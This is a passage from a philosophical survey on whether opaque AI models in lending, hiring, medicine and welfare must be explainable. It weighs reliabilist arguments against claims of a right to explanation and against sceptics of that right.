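Some defenders of opaque models point out that doctors have often had to act without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades although researchers are still unsure why. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, according to the theory of the time, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.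 These defenders argue that when knowledge of causes is as incomplete as it is in medicine, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. On their view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it will miss diagnoses it could have made.

Buijsman objects that aspirin and lithium are treatments, whereas a diagnostic model makes or supports decisions. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it. Other critics add that she knows which facts about her patient influenced her choice. She can look up the trial participants' ages and how many of them improved, and would hesitate if her patient were very different from them. When an opaque model recommends a treatment, she may learn only the treatment's chance of success.

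These critics also think that explaining is part of caring for a patient. A patient may refuse to believe an upsetting diagnosis until a doctor can explain what it is based on. A patient on a drug with severe side effects is more likely to keep taking it if she understands why the doctor chose it, and one who has to pick between treatments needs to know the reasons for each. A model's accuracy doesn't help the doctor give these explanations.

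The point about care is stronger than the point about lithium. A hospital could publish the ages and illnesses of the patients in a model's test data, and the model's error rates for each group, and the doctor could then reason about the model much as she reasons about a drug trial. But most accuracy figures measure how often a model's predictions match the labels in old records, whereas a trial of lithium measures whether patients who take it do better than patients who don't. To have that kind of evidence for a model, a hospital would have to compare patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not.

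### Other ways to get what explanations offer

People ask for explanations for several purposes, and a reliabilist can try to serve each purpose by other means. The philosopher Maya Krishnan took this approach in 2020. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises her treatment of three problems.

Krishnan addresses three problems. The first is how decision-makers can be justified in believing a model's output. She gives the reliabilist answer, that they are justified if the model is reliable. The second is discrimination. She argues that people can detect bias by looking at how outcomes are distributed between groups, and that developers can correct it without interpreting the model. The third is how to reconcile a model's output with a conflicting human judgment. She suggests that it is enough to know which features the model took into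 account.

The healthcare algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need supports Krishnan's view on discrimination, since Obermeyer and colleagues could find its bias without tracing its calculations. But they needed records of the patients' race and a measure of illness that was independent of the algorithm's target. Institutions that lack such data can't find the bias this way.

Her answer about conflicting judgments is weaker. A list of features would not have settled Herbert's disagreement with his company's hiring system. Buijsman also doubts the suggestion, because in several experiments people who saw how important each feature was to a model did not use its advice any better.

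### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Reliabilists often compare models to instruments and experts that people already trust. Durán and Jongsma point out that physicians are responsible for how they use MRI scanners even though they don't fully understand them, and Smart and colleagues compare a network to an expert bird-watcher. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that neither kind of comparison explains why anyone should trust deep learning.

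He first rules out relying on test results alone. Developers can often train many networks that do equally well on the same test data but behave very differently in use, and they cannot tell from the test results which one they have. Rare events make this worse, because in some domains extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Even a large test set then leaves out many kinds of case that will eventually come up.

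People have better grounds for trusting scientific instruments than a run of good results. Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas, that electron frees others, and the device registers the resulting charge. Users need good reason to think that the thing they are measuring causes the reading, but they need not understand the process in detail. Galileo improved his telescopes when nobody had an adequate theory of lenses. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure that scientists designed from known principles, and scientists can check those principles and the conditions under which they hold.

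Duede argues that a deep network fits neither description. It runs on a physical computer, but a mathematical function produces its output, and no direct causal process connects that output to the patient or the bird. The function is a procedure, but nobody designed it from principles they could now check.

Experts earn trust in another way. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician says she has proved it, even if he can't follow the proof. Her reputation justifies his trust only because other mathematicians can examine the proof. Duede argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them, so nobody who vouches for the network has checked its reasons.

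Duede thinks that deep learning's scientific successes show that trust in it is justified, but that philosophers have yet to work out what the justification is. He sees promise in the experiments that researchers now run on the models themselves. Durán can reply that his indicators include expert advice and a sound scientific background as well as test scores. But the first two reveal more about how people built a network than about which function it learned, and Duede is worried about the function. His argument therefore does not refute reliabilism as a theory of justification, but it makes it harder to show that a particular network is reliable.

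### Reliable for whom, and for how long

A single accuracy figure can hide a group of people for whom a model works badly. Suppose a bank's model is right about 95 percent of applicants overall but only 60 percent of those in a group that makes up one-twentieth of the total. If x is its accuracy for everyone else, then

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × x = 0.95

so x is about 96.8 percent. Among 10,000 applicants, the model is wrong about 200 of the 500 people in the group and about 300 of the other 9,500. The bank can truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, and an applicant from the group can truthfully reply that for people like her the model does little better than a coin.

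A reliabilist can answer that each group should be tested separately, and Durán accepts that an algorithm may be only *locally* reliable. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the United States, although he notes reports that IBM exaggerated its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgments.

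Separate testing has limits, however. A test set of 1,000 applicants would contain about 50 people from the group. If the model were right about 30 of them, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be from 46 to 74 percent. Groups that combine several characteristics are even smaller, and nobody can separately test the model on a group they haven't thought of.

Reliabilism also faces what epistemologists call the *generality problem*. A bank's prediction about an applicant can be described as the model applied to all applicants, to applicants in her group, or to self-employed women of 43 in her town. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and reliabilism includes no rule for choosing which one determines whether the bank's belief about her is justified. If the bank describes the process so narrowly that it covers only her, the rate is either 0 or 100 percent. Banks can settle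 on groupings that are useful in practice, but an applicant may fairly ask why they chose the grouping that makes their model look good.

A reliable model can also become unreliable. A model fitted to borrowers in a period of low interest rates may misjudge people who borrow after rates have risen, even though the model itself has not changed. Smart and colleagues warn that anyone who takes the reliabilist view should watch for such drift and keep checking that a model still fits the people it serves. On Durán's account, if failures persist, the algorithm is no longer reliable and people are no longer justified in believing its outputs. This answer is sound in principle, but it requires reliability to be proven continually, which is hard for a bank because it can check its predictions only for the applicants it accepted.

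### From believing a prediction to acting on it

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it can justify what an institution then does to someone. They argue that people must be able to challenge a decision with serious consequences, and that someone must answer for it. A prisoner whose risk score has lengthened his sentence can't tell the model about circumstances that ought to count in his favour. Smart and colleagues propose surrounding a model with a moral "wrapper" of human processes, designed and tested so that people can contest its outputs and hold its designers and users to account.

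Durán and Jongsma concede that justified belief in a result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can say that they are putting safety first, and the algorithm's reliability doesn't settle which of them is right. Durán and Jongsma also deny that opacity in itself threatens patients' autonomy. In their view, if a system offers a patient only one treatment, the lack of choice wrongs her, and a transparent system could also offer only one.

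In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear these algorithms. They emphasize the gap between epistemic and normative justification. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one worry several commentators shared was that reliabilism is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

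Opacity is only part of the problem that Smart and colleagues describe. Washington's teachers couldn't reason with IMPACT's regression either, even though its formulas were public. To contest an output, a person needs an official with the authority to set it aside. That official needs grounds to do so, and if all she knows about the model is that it is right 95 percent of the time, she has a strong reason to leave its output alone. A procedure for contesting an opaque model's outputs may therefore exist on paper but change very few decisions.

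Buijsman suggests that the reliabilist view can be read as a moral position after all. He thinks its defenders rely on an outcome-based idea of procedural justice, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, though none of them puts it this way. Under this idea, called *imperfect procedural justice*, there is a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure, but no procedure is certain to reach it. For example, a criminal trial should convict the guilty and free the innocent. Lawyers, impartial judges and rules of evidence make the right verdict more likely but don't guarantee it. The procedure is just if it gets the right result often enough, and a particular verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure consistently, even if the verdict is wrong.

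By this reasoning, the bank's refusal alone would not give a woman who would have repaid her loan grounds for complaint, because the bank used the same rarely mistaken procedure on her as on everyone else. This gives reliabilists the moral argument they seemed to lack, but Durán and Jongsma could not adopt it without qualification, since they deny that reliable results are enough to justify action.

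Buijsman then argues that, even judging by outcomes, we should measure how well the whole decision procedure works rather than the model's accuracy. In most serious cases a person makes the final decision, and experiments have found that people often ignore good advice from a model or follow bad advice. The procedure also includes what happens after a mistake. An institution that can't find out why a mistake happened may repeat it for years, so a slightly less accurate model whose errors people can trace might lead to better decisions in the long run.

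A reliabilist can accept all this and test the model, staff and appeals together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) moves in this direction by treating *complementarity*, roughly the ability of a person and a model to do better together than either does alone, as one more indicator of reliability. It also defines what reliability provides more cautiously, as defeasible reasons to use a model's outputs in action and further deliberation. A doctor could have such reasons without knowing her patient's risk, so this version of the view may survive the argument from safety even if that argument is sound.

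Buijsman concedes that if an opaque model still leads to better decisions, all things considered, people who care only about outcomes have no grounds to object to it. But many people care about more than outcomes. He cites legal theorists who hold that a court should let a defendant speak and present evidence even when it would have reached the right verdict without hearing her.

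## The view that affected people are owed explanations

Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* implies that Sarah Bax had grounds for complaint even if IMPACT's scores were accurate, much like a defendant whom the court refuses to hear. Other philosophers reach much the same conclusion from different premises. The differences matter in practice because a bank could meet the requirements of one argument but not those of another.

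### The interest in informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A right limits what people or institutions may do at their own discretion, and the limit is justified because unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results. A proposed right has to meet three conditions. It must protect an interest that is morally weighty, widespread and under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. And the burden it imposes must be one that nobody, including the institutions that bear it, could reasonably reject.

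The right must also be a claim that someone else has a duty to meet. If the loan applicant were only free to ask why the bank refused her, the bank would have no duty to answer.

This interest is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. Vredenburgh introduces it with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and the authorities execute him a year later. He never learns the rules, so he could not have tried to obey them and cannot show that he complied.

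Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities. *Representation* is the ability to have one's interests taken into account, for example by telling a regulator that a proposed lending rule should not count home addresses. *Agency* is the ability to plan around the rules. Someone who knows that missed payments count heavily can pay on time for two years before she applies for a mortgage. *Accountability* is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness put right, as when the bank has recorded another customer's missed payment as hers. Agency depends partly on accountability, because it makes little sense to plan for years around rules if one could never correct mistakes in how they are applied.

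People have this interest because they live among large institutions. In a hierarchy, some people make rules for others and may abuse that power. Even if they don't, the rule-makers know little about the lives of the people affected. Vredenburgh limits the duty to explain to institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, either because they coerce people or because they distribute goods that people can hardly do without. The duty doesn't extend to every hierarchy, since hierarchies do a lot of good and explanations cost money. Punishment is the clearest case for the duty, because a state may punish people only if they had the opportunity to obey the law, which they don't have if the law is secret.

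This argument applies to paper bureaucracies as much as to machine learning. It applies to lenders with some qualification, because an applicant can avoid any one bank. But if no bank will explain its rules, she can avoid them all only by giving up on buying a house. Under this argument, a music service doesn't owe its listeners an explanation, even if nobody can explain its recommendations.

### What the right contains

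Vredenburgh derives what institutions must explain from the information each ability requires. Representation and accountability require *rule-based normative explanations*, which state the relevant rules and the main normative reasons for having them, or for thinking that the institution applied them appropriately. Agency requires *rule-based causal explanations*, which combine the rules with generalisations about what tends to cause the outcome the institution is looking for across a whole population. A bank would say what helps borrowers repay, but would not have to trace how its model arrived at 22 percent for this applicant.

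People need to know the reasons for rules as well as the rules themselves. In 2017, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. Vredenburgh imagines that the commission had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally. Most people would not have known what was at stake, so they could not have given an answer that reflected their interests. When people know the reasons for a proposal, they can weigh and dispute them.

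Under this right, the bank must give the applicant its rules and some information about why they are appropriate. It does not have to disclose the motivating reasons behind a particular decision, persuade her, or give reasons that every citizen should find acceptable.

### Why evidence of unfairness is not enough

Institutions might object that people can defend themselves with much less. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, a young American, applied for several low-skill service jobs. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer turned him down. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before, though nobody at his earlier jobs had complained about his behaviour since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment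 Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles such cases.

No employer explained its decision to Behm, but evidence from a friend was enough for the complaint, and evidence is easier to provide than explanations. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realise that the employer used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy. Unless she knows why the employer considers the score relevant, she is badly placed to object.

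This reply shows that evidence is of little use to people without expertise. But giving everyone in Behm's position a lawyer would also solve that problem, and employers could still keep their reasons to themselves. Vredenburgh wants people to have free expert help, but as a supplement to explanations. The better argument for requiring both is that a lawyer who knows only that Behm scored "red" still has to guess what the employer thought the test measured. Vredenburgh also acknowledges that protections against discrimination may be unusual, and that the case does not show that employers must explain most of their decisions.

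### Cost and intelligibility

An explanation is useful only if it is true and its recipient can understand it. A simple explanation of a complex system may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Institutions could tailor an explanation to each person, but this would require a lot of data and staff time. The right to an explanation therefore seems either worthless to the people who hold it or too expensive for the institutions that must honour it.

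Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people high-level descriptions of their rules and free access to experts. Institutions can keep using a complex model and explain it with a simpler one, once they have checked that the two models' outputs match on new cases. British guidance on workplace discipline already expects employers to have clear rules and to record their reasons for acting, which suggests that the burden of explaining decisions is manageable.

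Vredenburgh uses the Australian government's system for detecting welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, to show that people can correct mistakes with general information. The system spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights in the year. (Vredenburgh says it divided by 24, but a year has 26 fortnights.) Suppose a fruit picker earns 26,000 dollars over 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefits. Her average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the system counts her as having earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported zero, and it sends her a debt notice. After campaigners publicised the method, people with irregular work could see the mistake and dispute their debts. They didn't need to know anything more about how the system had handled their own case.

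The example is a little too convenient, because Robodebt's error lay in a single division that anyone with payslips could check. A bank could give an equally general description by saying that its network estimates risk from income, debts, missed payments and address, but that would not reveal any mistake.

Vredenburgh's second answer for cases where general rules reveal too little is to look for patterns. The EEOC treats hiring one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate as a warning sign. If a company hires 50 percent of the men who apply and 35 percent of the women, the ratio is 70 percent, and the company has to justify its procedure. Free experts could also find such patterns, since they see many cases from the same institution. Vredenburgh's model for them is the welfare caseworker. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices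 accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask what the notices meant. A state senator recalled that before automation, people could call a caseworker and find out which signature was missing.

Some models may be too complex for any simple description to be accurate. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, a critic's paper, argues that what people want from an explanation may be "difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems". Vredenburgh responds that the duty to explain depends on the kind of decision. If little is at stake, the right to an explanation doesn't apply. If an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things to which people are entitled, it may not use an opaque procedure that leaves them unable to learn how to comply. If it distributes important benefits for which people compete, a rougher explanation may do, as long as the competitors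 are equally well informed. Vredenburgh suggests that credit can count as an entitlement, and American lenders already have to give the principal reasons for each refusal. The argument could therefore rule out some models altogether, rather than only requiring better refusal letters.

### Explanations for the public

Vredenburgh thinks explanations are owed to the people a decision affects. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the powerful owe them mainly to the political community. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Power threatens freedom and equality even when it is used well, so besides using it well, the powerful must follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it. Lazar thinks this right comes from the community's authorisation.

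He then argues for a *publicity requirement*, which says that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the powerful meet these conditions. Suppose a town appoints 1,000 litter constables, but a computer picks them in secret and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. The town did appoint him, but he can't show it. Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give him any authority. One could reply that the stranger has authority but can't prove it. Even then, people would have good reason to insist on proof, so the practical demand for publicity doesn't depend on Lazar's claim about the nature of authority.

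Since explanations are owed mainly to the community, an institution need not explain every decision. It must be able to explain its system when asked, and sometimes it can do so privately to the community's representatives. Lazar thinks the military should explain its use of AI to civilian overseers but not to the enemy. On the same principle, a bank that fears applicants will game its model could show the model to a regulator.

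Lazar also answers the reliabilist argument that patients would rather have an effective treatment than one that doctors can explain. In medicine, researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Many institutions that use models to exercise power lack all three advantages. A bank and an applicant, for example, want different things, and the bank can check only some of its predictions.

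Yet Lazar's view applies less clearly to a bank than to a welfare agency. Some companies, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, exercise power on the public's behalf. Others merely have the public's permission to operate in a market, and Lazar allows that the full procedural standards may not apply to them. Ordinary lenders seem to belong to this second group.

Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, also wants explanations of whole systems, but thinks publishing technical details would mostly empower AI experts at private companies. Pamuk asks governments for *system-level justifications*, which explain why a system's distribution of benefits and burdens meets standards that the public has settled through politics.

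Any such defence has to appeal to some standard, and people disagree about standards. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a customer who demands a justification after a bank's system refuses her a loan. The bank cites the past success of its machine learning methods, but she is sceptical of machine learning. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if hers do, anyone with unusual views can veto even the most careful model. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) hold that decisions must be justified in the eyes of the people who receive them. This condition raises the same difficulty unless there is some limit on what those people may demand.

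Binns's solution is *public reason*, the principle that those who impose rules on others must justify them on grounds that all reasonable people can share. Under this principle, a government may not coerce atheists for reasons that only Catholics accept, and the bank may appeal to equality of opportunity or well-established science, but not to a controversial doctrine of its own. The principle excludes some bad justifications, but it may not settle the difficult cases. For example, reasonable people disagree about whether a bank may judge a careful payer by her neighbours' records, and both sides can appeal to fairness.

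Lazar thinks justification isn't enough, however good the shared grounds. A justification can show that a decision was acceptable without showing how the bank reached it or who had the authority to make it. He adds that the public may need explanations most when a decision has no justification.

### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, begin with a customer who agrees to let a company use her data. Her consent has four parts: the customer, the company, what she permits it to do to her, and the explanation of what it will do under which she permits it. With machine learning, that explanation is bound to be incomplete, because the company can't say in advance exactly which data its system will use or what it will infer from them.

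Kim and Routledge conclude that informed consent must also involve trust. When the company asks the customer for her agreement, it invites her to rely on it in situations neither can foresee, much as a promise does. She can reasonably accept only if the company is ready to answer for what happens later. It therefore owes her a *remedial explanation* if its system harms or wrongs her, and an *updating explanation* if she simply wants to know whether to keep trusting the company. Both must cover how the system works and what it did in her case.

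Kim and Routledge's main example is the Apple Card, launched in August 2019. Jamie Hansson and her husband David both applied. They filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher, but he received a credit limit twenty times hers. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, which developed the card with Apple, said it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge argue that Jamie Hansson should have received an understandable explanation of how the result came about, including the specific features the system used.

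The weakest step in Kim and Routledge's argument is the claim that readiness to explain provides assurance in a way nothing else can. Independent audits, or a guarantee that someone will reconsider her case, might reassure a customer just as well. Kim and Routledge also accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary, so their argument supports a weaker case for explanations to Washington's teachers or people on welfare. Lazar points out that consent has moral force only when people have a reasonable alternative, and even a borrower may not have one if she needs a mortgage.

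### Autonomy and the ability to plan

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) tries to show that opacity is a problem even when nothing else is wrong. In his example, a government fills all its jobs with an algorithm called GOV-1. No person or machine selects better candidates. GOV-1 is fair, the public trusts it, and anyone it rejects can have another system reconsider the application. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job therefore can't tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad, or how much time she can spare for her friends and playing the sitar.

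Vaassen's remedy follows from his definition of opacity. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causes of its outputs. Roughly, a factor causes an output if changing that factor while holding the other causes fixed changes the output or its probability. An applicant therefore needs to know which changes to her application would reliably affect the output. She doesn't need the code or an account of fragile patterns, such as a small group's chances improving by 0.02 percent if their Twitter handles contain no numerals. A list of active network nodes wouldn't help her either.

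GOV-1 is a good test for reliabilists because it meets all their requirements and the student still has a complaint. This doesn't prove that her complaint outweighs the benefit of having the best officials. Addressing it may also reduce that benefit, since people who know which answers raise their scores may change their answers without becoming better candidates.

Vredenburgh tries to limit this kind of gaming by having decision-makers explain what causes the desired outcome, such as repaying a loan. Binns mentions online lenders that have tracked whether applicants use capital letters correctly. If correct capitals reliably raised a score, Vaassen would want applicants to know. Under Vredenburgh's proposal, a lender would have to disclose and defend a rule about capitals, but its causal advice would leave capitals out, because learning to use them correctly doesn't help people repay.

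Some philosophers derive the right to an explanation from *deliberative agency*, a person's ability to form judgments and plans for their own reasons. They think people have this right when they need the explanation for something central to their lives and some person or institution is responsible for providing it. In their view, the right applies equally to human and machine judgments. If an overworked doctor calls a patient, tells him he needs heart surgery and hangs up, the patient has the same grievance as one whose diagnosis came from a computer. They compare withholding an explanation to lying, which also prevents people from making their own choices.

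These philosophers want answers to the question "What for?" and not merely "How come?" If someone asks a man why he ordered the vegetarian dish, he could say that his parents were vegetarians, which answers "How come?", or that eating less meat reduces emissions, which answers "What for?" Only the second answer gives a reason that the person asking can assess. A list of the inputs that affected a credit score answers only "How come?", so it could satisfy Vaassen without giving the applicant the explanation that this view requires.

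### Due consideration

Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that automated systems sometimes violate duties of consideration that decision-makers owe to decision subjects. Some of these duties concern evidence, and the paper discusses accuracy, evidence that decision-makers ignore, and evidence that it would be immoral to use. Others are practical and concern matters such as the rule for turning evidence into a decision, like the bank's 15 percent threshold. Violations of these duties count heavily against opaque systems.

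On this approach, the bank can wrong an applicant before it writes to her. Suppose she missed payments while in hospital and sends the bank a letter from her doctor, but the model has no field for such a letter and no employee reads it. The bank could explain its refusal perfectly and still have failed to consider evidence it had. An explanation matters here partly because she would find it hard to discover the failure without one.

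### What the bank would have to say

Applied to the refused loan, these arguments lead to different statements for different audiences.

| Argument | Main audience | What the bank would have to say |
|---|---|---|
| Informed self-advocacy, in *The Right to Explanation* | The applicant, with free expert help | Its main rules, including the 15 percent threshold, why they are appropriate, and what generally helps borrowers repay |
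| Publicity, in Lazar | The political community, perhaps through a regulator | What data and rules the system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, how robust its outputs are, and who is responsible for it |
| Public reason, in Binns | The applicant | Where the data came from, how often the model errs, and why the threshold is reasonable, on grounds that she can share |
| Trust, in Kim and Routledge | People who agreed to the use of their data | What it plans to do with the data and, afterwards, how the system works and which features affected her result |
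| Autonomy, in Vaassen | Applicants and people who may apply | Which changes to an application reliably change the result |
| Deliberative agency | People whose important plans depend on the loan | Why her record is a reason to refuse her, and why the bank relied on the model |
| Due consideration, in Behrends and colleagues | The applicant | Whether it took proper account of the evidence about her and used a defensible rule |

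A bank could meet Lazar's main demand by opening its model to a regulator, yet deny the applicant everything that Vredenburgh thinks she needs by sending her a one-line refusal. Lazar regards the duty to the public and the duty to the applicant as complementary, but an applicant who doesn't care why the bank refused her can waive only her own claim to an explanation, not the public's.

The arguments also differ in scope. The deliberative agency view covers a friend or partner who makes an important decision without explaining it, whereas Vredenburgh's right covers only institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. Critics think even this may be too broad. According to MINT's summary, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

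On a stricter view than Vredenburgh's, a justification must cite the reasons for the particular decision. People want similar individual attention in their personal lives. The philosopher Samuel Dishaw notes in an abstract on PhilArchive that they often want others to understand them and not merely believe them. With a loan, individual attention also has a practical use, because a rule that is sensible in general can fit one person badly. The rule about missed payments does so if the applicant missed hers because the bank's website was down. Vredenburgh would rely on the published rules and a free expert to reveal such a case. That may work when the bank has a rule about missed payments that the expert can examine. But if the bank knows only that its model estimated a 22 percent risk, it can truthfully tell her that this is above its threshold, but not what in her record justified refusing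 her.

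## The view that there is no general right to an explanation

Sceptics about the right to an explanation doubt that an explanation is usually the best thing to give an applicant whose bank can tell her only that her risk is above its threshold. They can still accept that the bank has left her with a real problem. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) conclude in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

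Some decisions don't need an explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) mentions a driver filmed running a red light. A description of what happened is enough to justify the ticket. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, also exempts decisions with little at stake. The sceptics' claim is bolder because it extends to decisions about loans, jobs and welfare payments.

### Three rights under one name

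Karlan and Kugelberg think that people who demand "a right to an explanation" may want different things: an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, an explanation based on public reason (the requirement of shared grounds that Binns also defends), or a higher-level account of a whole system of automated decision-making. They argue that each of these rights is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure the good it is meant to protect.

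The refused loan shows how these objections could apply. If the bank has recorded another customer's missed payment as the applicant's, she needs to see her file and have it corrected, and an account of the model's calculations would add nothing. If she wants to know which combination of forty facts pushed her score over the threshold, there may be no true answer simple enough for her to follow. Under the public reason version, the bank may have no shared grounds to offer on disputed questions such as the use of neighbours' records. If the system disadvantages certain streets, an inspector with all the bank's records will probably discover this sooner than customers who each read a description of the system.

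Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar uses of social and natural science in policy. Suppose a government's flood model places a house in a high-risk zone, which halves its value. The owner may lose more than someone who is refused a loan, but few people campaign for her right to an explanation of the model. This objection works against anyone who limits the right to automated decisions. It has less force against Vredenburgh, whose argument already covers paper-based bureaucracies and could also cover the flood model.

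Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation can secure an important good, for example when nothing else would reveal that a particular decision was unjustified. But they consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right.

It is hard to know how rare these cases are, since by definition nobody finds the mistakes unless somebody explains the decisions. The argument for a general right is also stronger because the mistakes are scattered. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people a year, and 20 of the refusals are mistakes that only an explanation would reveal. Explaining all 10,000 refusals is an expensive way to find 20 mistakes, but if nobody can tell in advance which 20 they are, the bank can't limit its explanations to the people who need them. The sceptic has to show that something cheaper, such as reviewing any refusal on request, would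 find most of the same mistakes.

### Asking a machine for its reasons

The philosopher Elanor Taylor reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an explanation would have to contain. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, she starts from the idea that one can at least partly explain an event by identifying a *difference-maker*, a factor without which the event would not have happened. If a window would not have broken without someone throwing a rock, the throw helps explain why it broke. Which difference-makers are worth mentioning depends on who is asking. An engineer asking about a stolen car may want to know how the thief broke the glass, while a friend of the thief may want to know why he stole it.

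Taylor then imagines that a lender refuses her a mortgage and tells her that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. That may be enough if she wants to do better next time. To know whether the refusal was fair, she has to ask why loan history mattered. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may merely correlate with being well off, in which case the lender's rule could entrench existing inequality. Her other example is a YouTube recommendation with the explanation "This video is similar to others you have watched." That sounds harmless, but less so if the system favours similar videos for this viewer because people who watch conspiracy theories tend to binge.

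In such cases, Taylor argues, people want a *reason explanation*, one that gives the agent's own motivations for what it did. This creates three problems for the right:

1. Difference-makers may not be reliably available for complex systems. It doesn't help to say that an explanation exists in principle, because people need explanations they can actually use.
2. Reason explanations may not exist at all. Asking an automated system for its reasons is, she thinks, like asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company behind the system has reasons, but it often keeps them secret.
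3. If the case for explanations is sound, it justifies far more scrutiny of banks, hospitals and governments than anyone applied to actuaries or bank managers. Taylor doesn't regard this as a refutation, but she thinks the case must be very strong to justify such an overhaul.

The second problem looks the most serious. Baum and colleagues would dispute it, since on their functional account a system can have motivating reasons without being aware of anything. But the mortgage example doesn't depend on that dispute. The lender can check whether people with short loan histories default more often than equally wealthy people with long ones. If they don't, loan history is probably standing in for wealth. The lender can find this out without getting reasons from the model, and the people who built the model can then say whether they are willing to defend using loan history. Company secrecy is a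 better reason to require disclosure than to give up on explanations.

### Judging systems by their results

Taylor recommends evaluating automated decisions by their effects on people. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, that alone justifies a political response, whatever the cause. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

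Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, support a similar change on practical grounds. Individual rights over data have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person to learn about and use them. They also warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information that looks like a remedy but does little for them. They would keep individual rights but pay more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. In their subtitle, they ask whether a "right to better decisions" should replace the right to an explanation.

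In the bank's case, an outside body would regularly compare refusals and defaults across groups and order changes when the results were unacceptable. Taylor lists several goods that explanations are supposed to promote, including fairness, protection from wider social harm and personal autonomy. Outcome tests do well on the first two. She admits that it is unclear how well they serve each good, and they most obviously fall short on autonomy. If a report shows that the bank treats every district equally, the applicant still doesn't know whether to pay off her credit card or wait a year, or whether the bank has confused her with another customer.

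Outcomes and explanations are also harder to separate than the proposal suggests. During the Covid pandemic, automated calculations replaced final examinations for many British school students. The calculations took each school's expected performance into account, so students at underperforming schools received lower grades, and there was a public outcry. The grades were the outcome, but people protested partly because they knew how the calculation treated schools. Without that knowledge, a strong student at a weak school might have been unable to tell why their grade was disappointing.

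### When a checkable explanation costs accuracy

Cordasco and Véliz address Vredenburgh's argument more directly in a 2026 article in the Journal of Business Ethics. Véliz was also among the critics who saw reasons to fear black-box algorithms in medicine, so she is not an enthusiast for opaque models. Cordasco and Véliz grant that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy and ask whether that interest can support a general right to an explanation.

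Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is *reliable*, meaning that it tracks the truth, and *verifiable*, meaning that someone can check it independently. An applicant can't defend herself with a false account of why she lost, or with one she has to take on faith. But they argue that reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria for a good choice and can't set them in advance.

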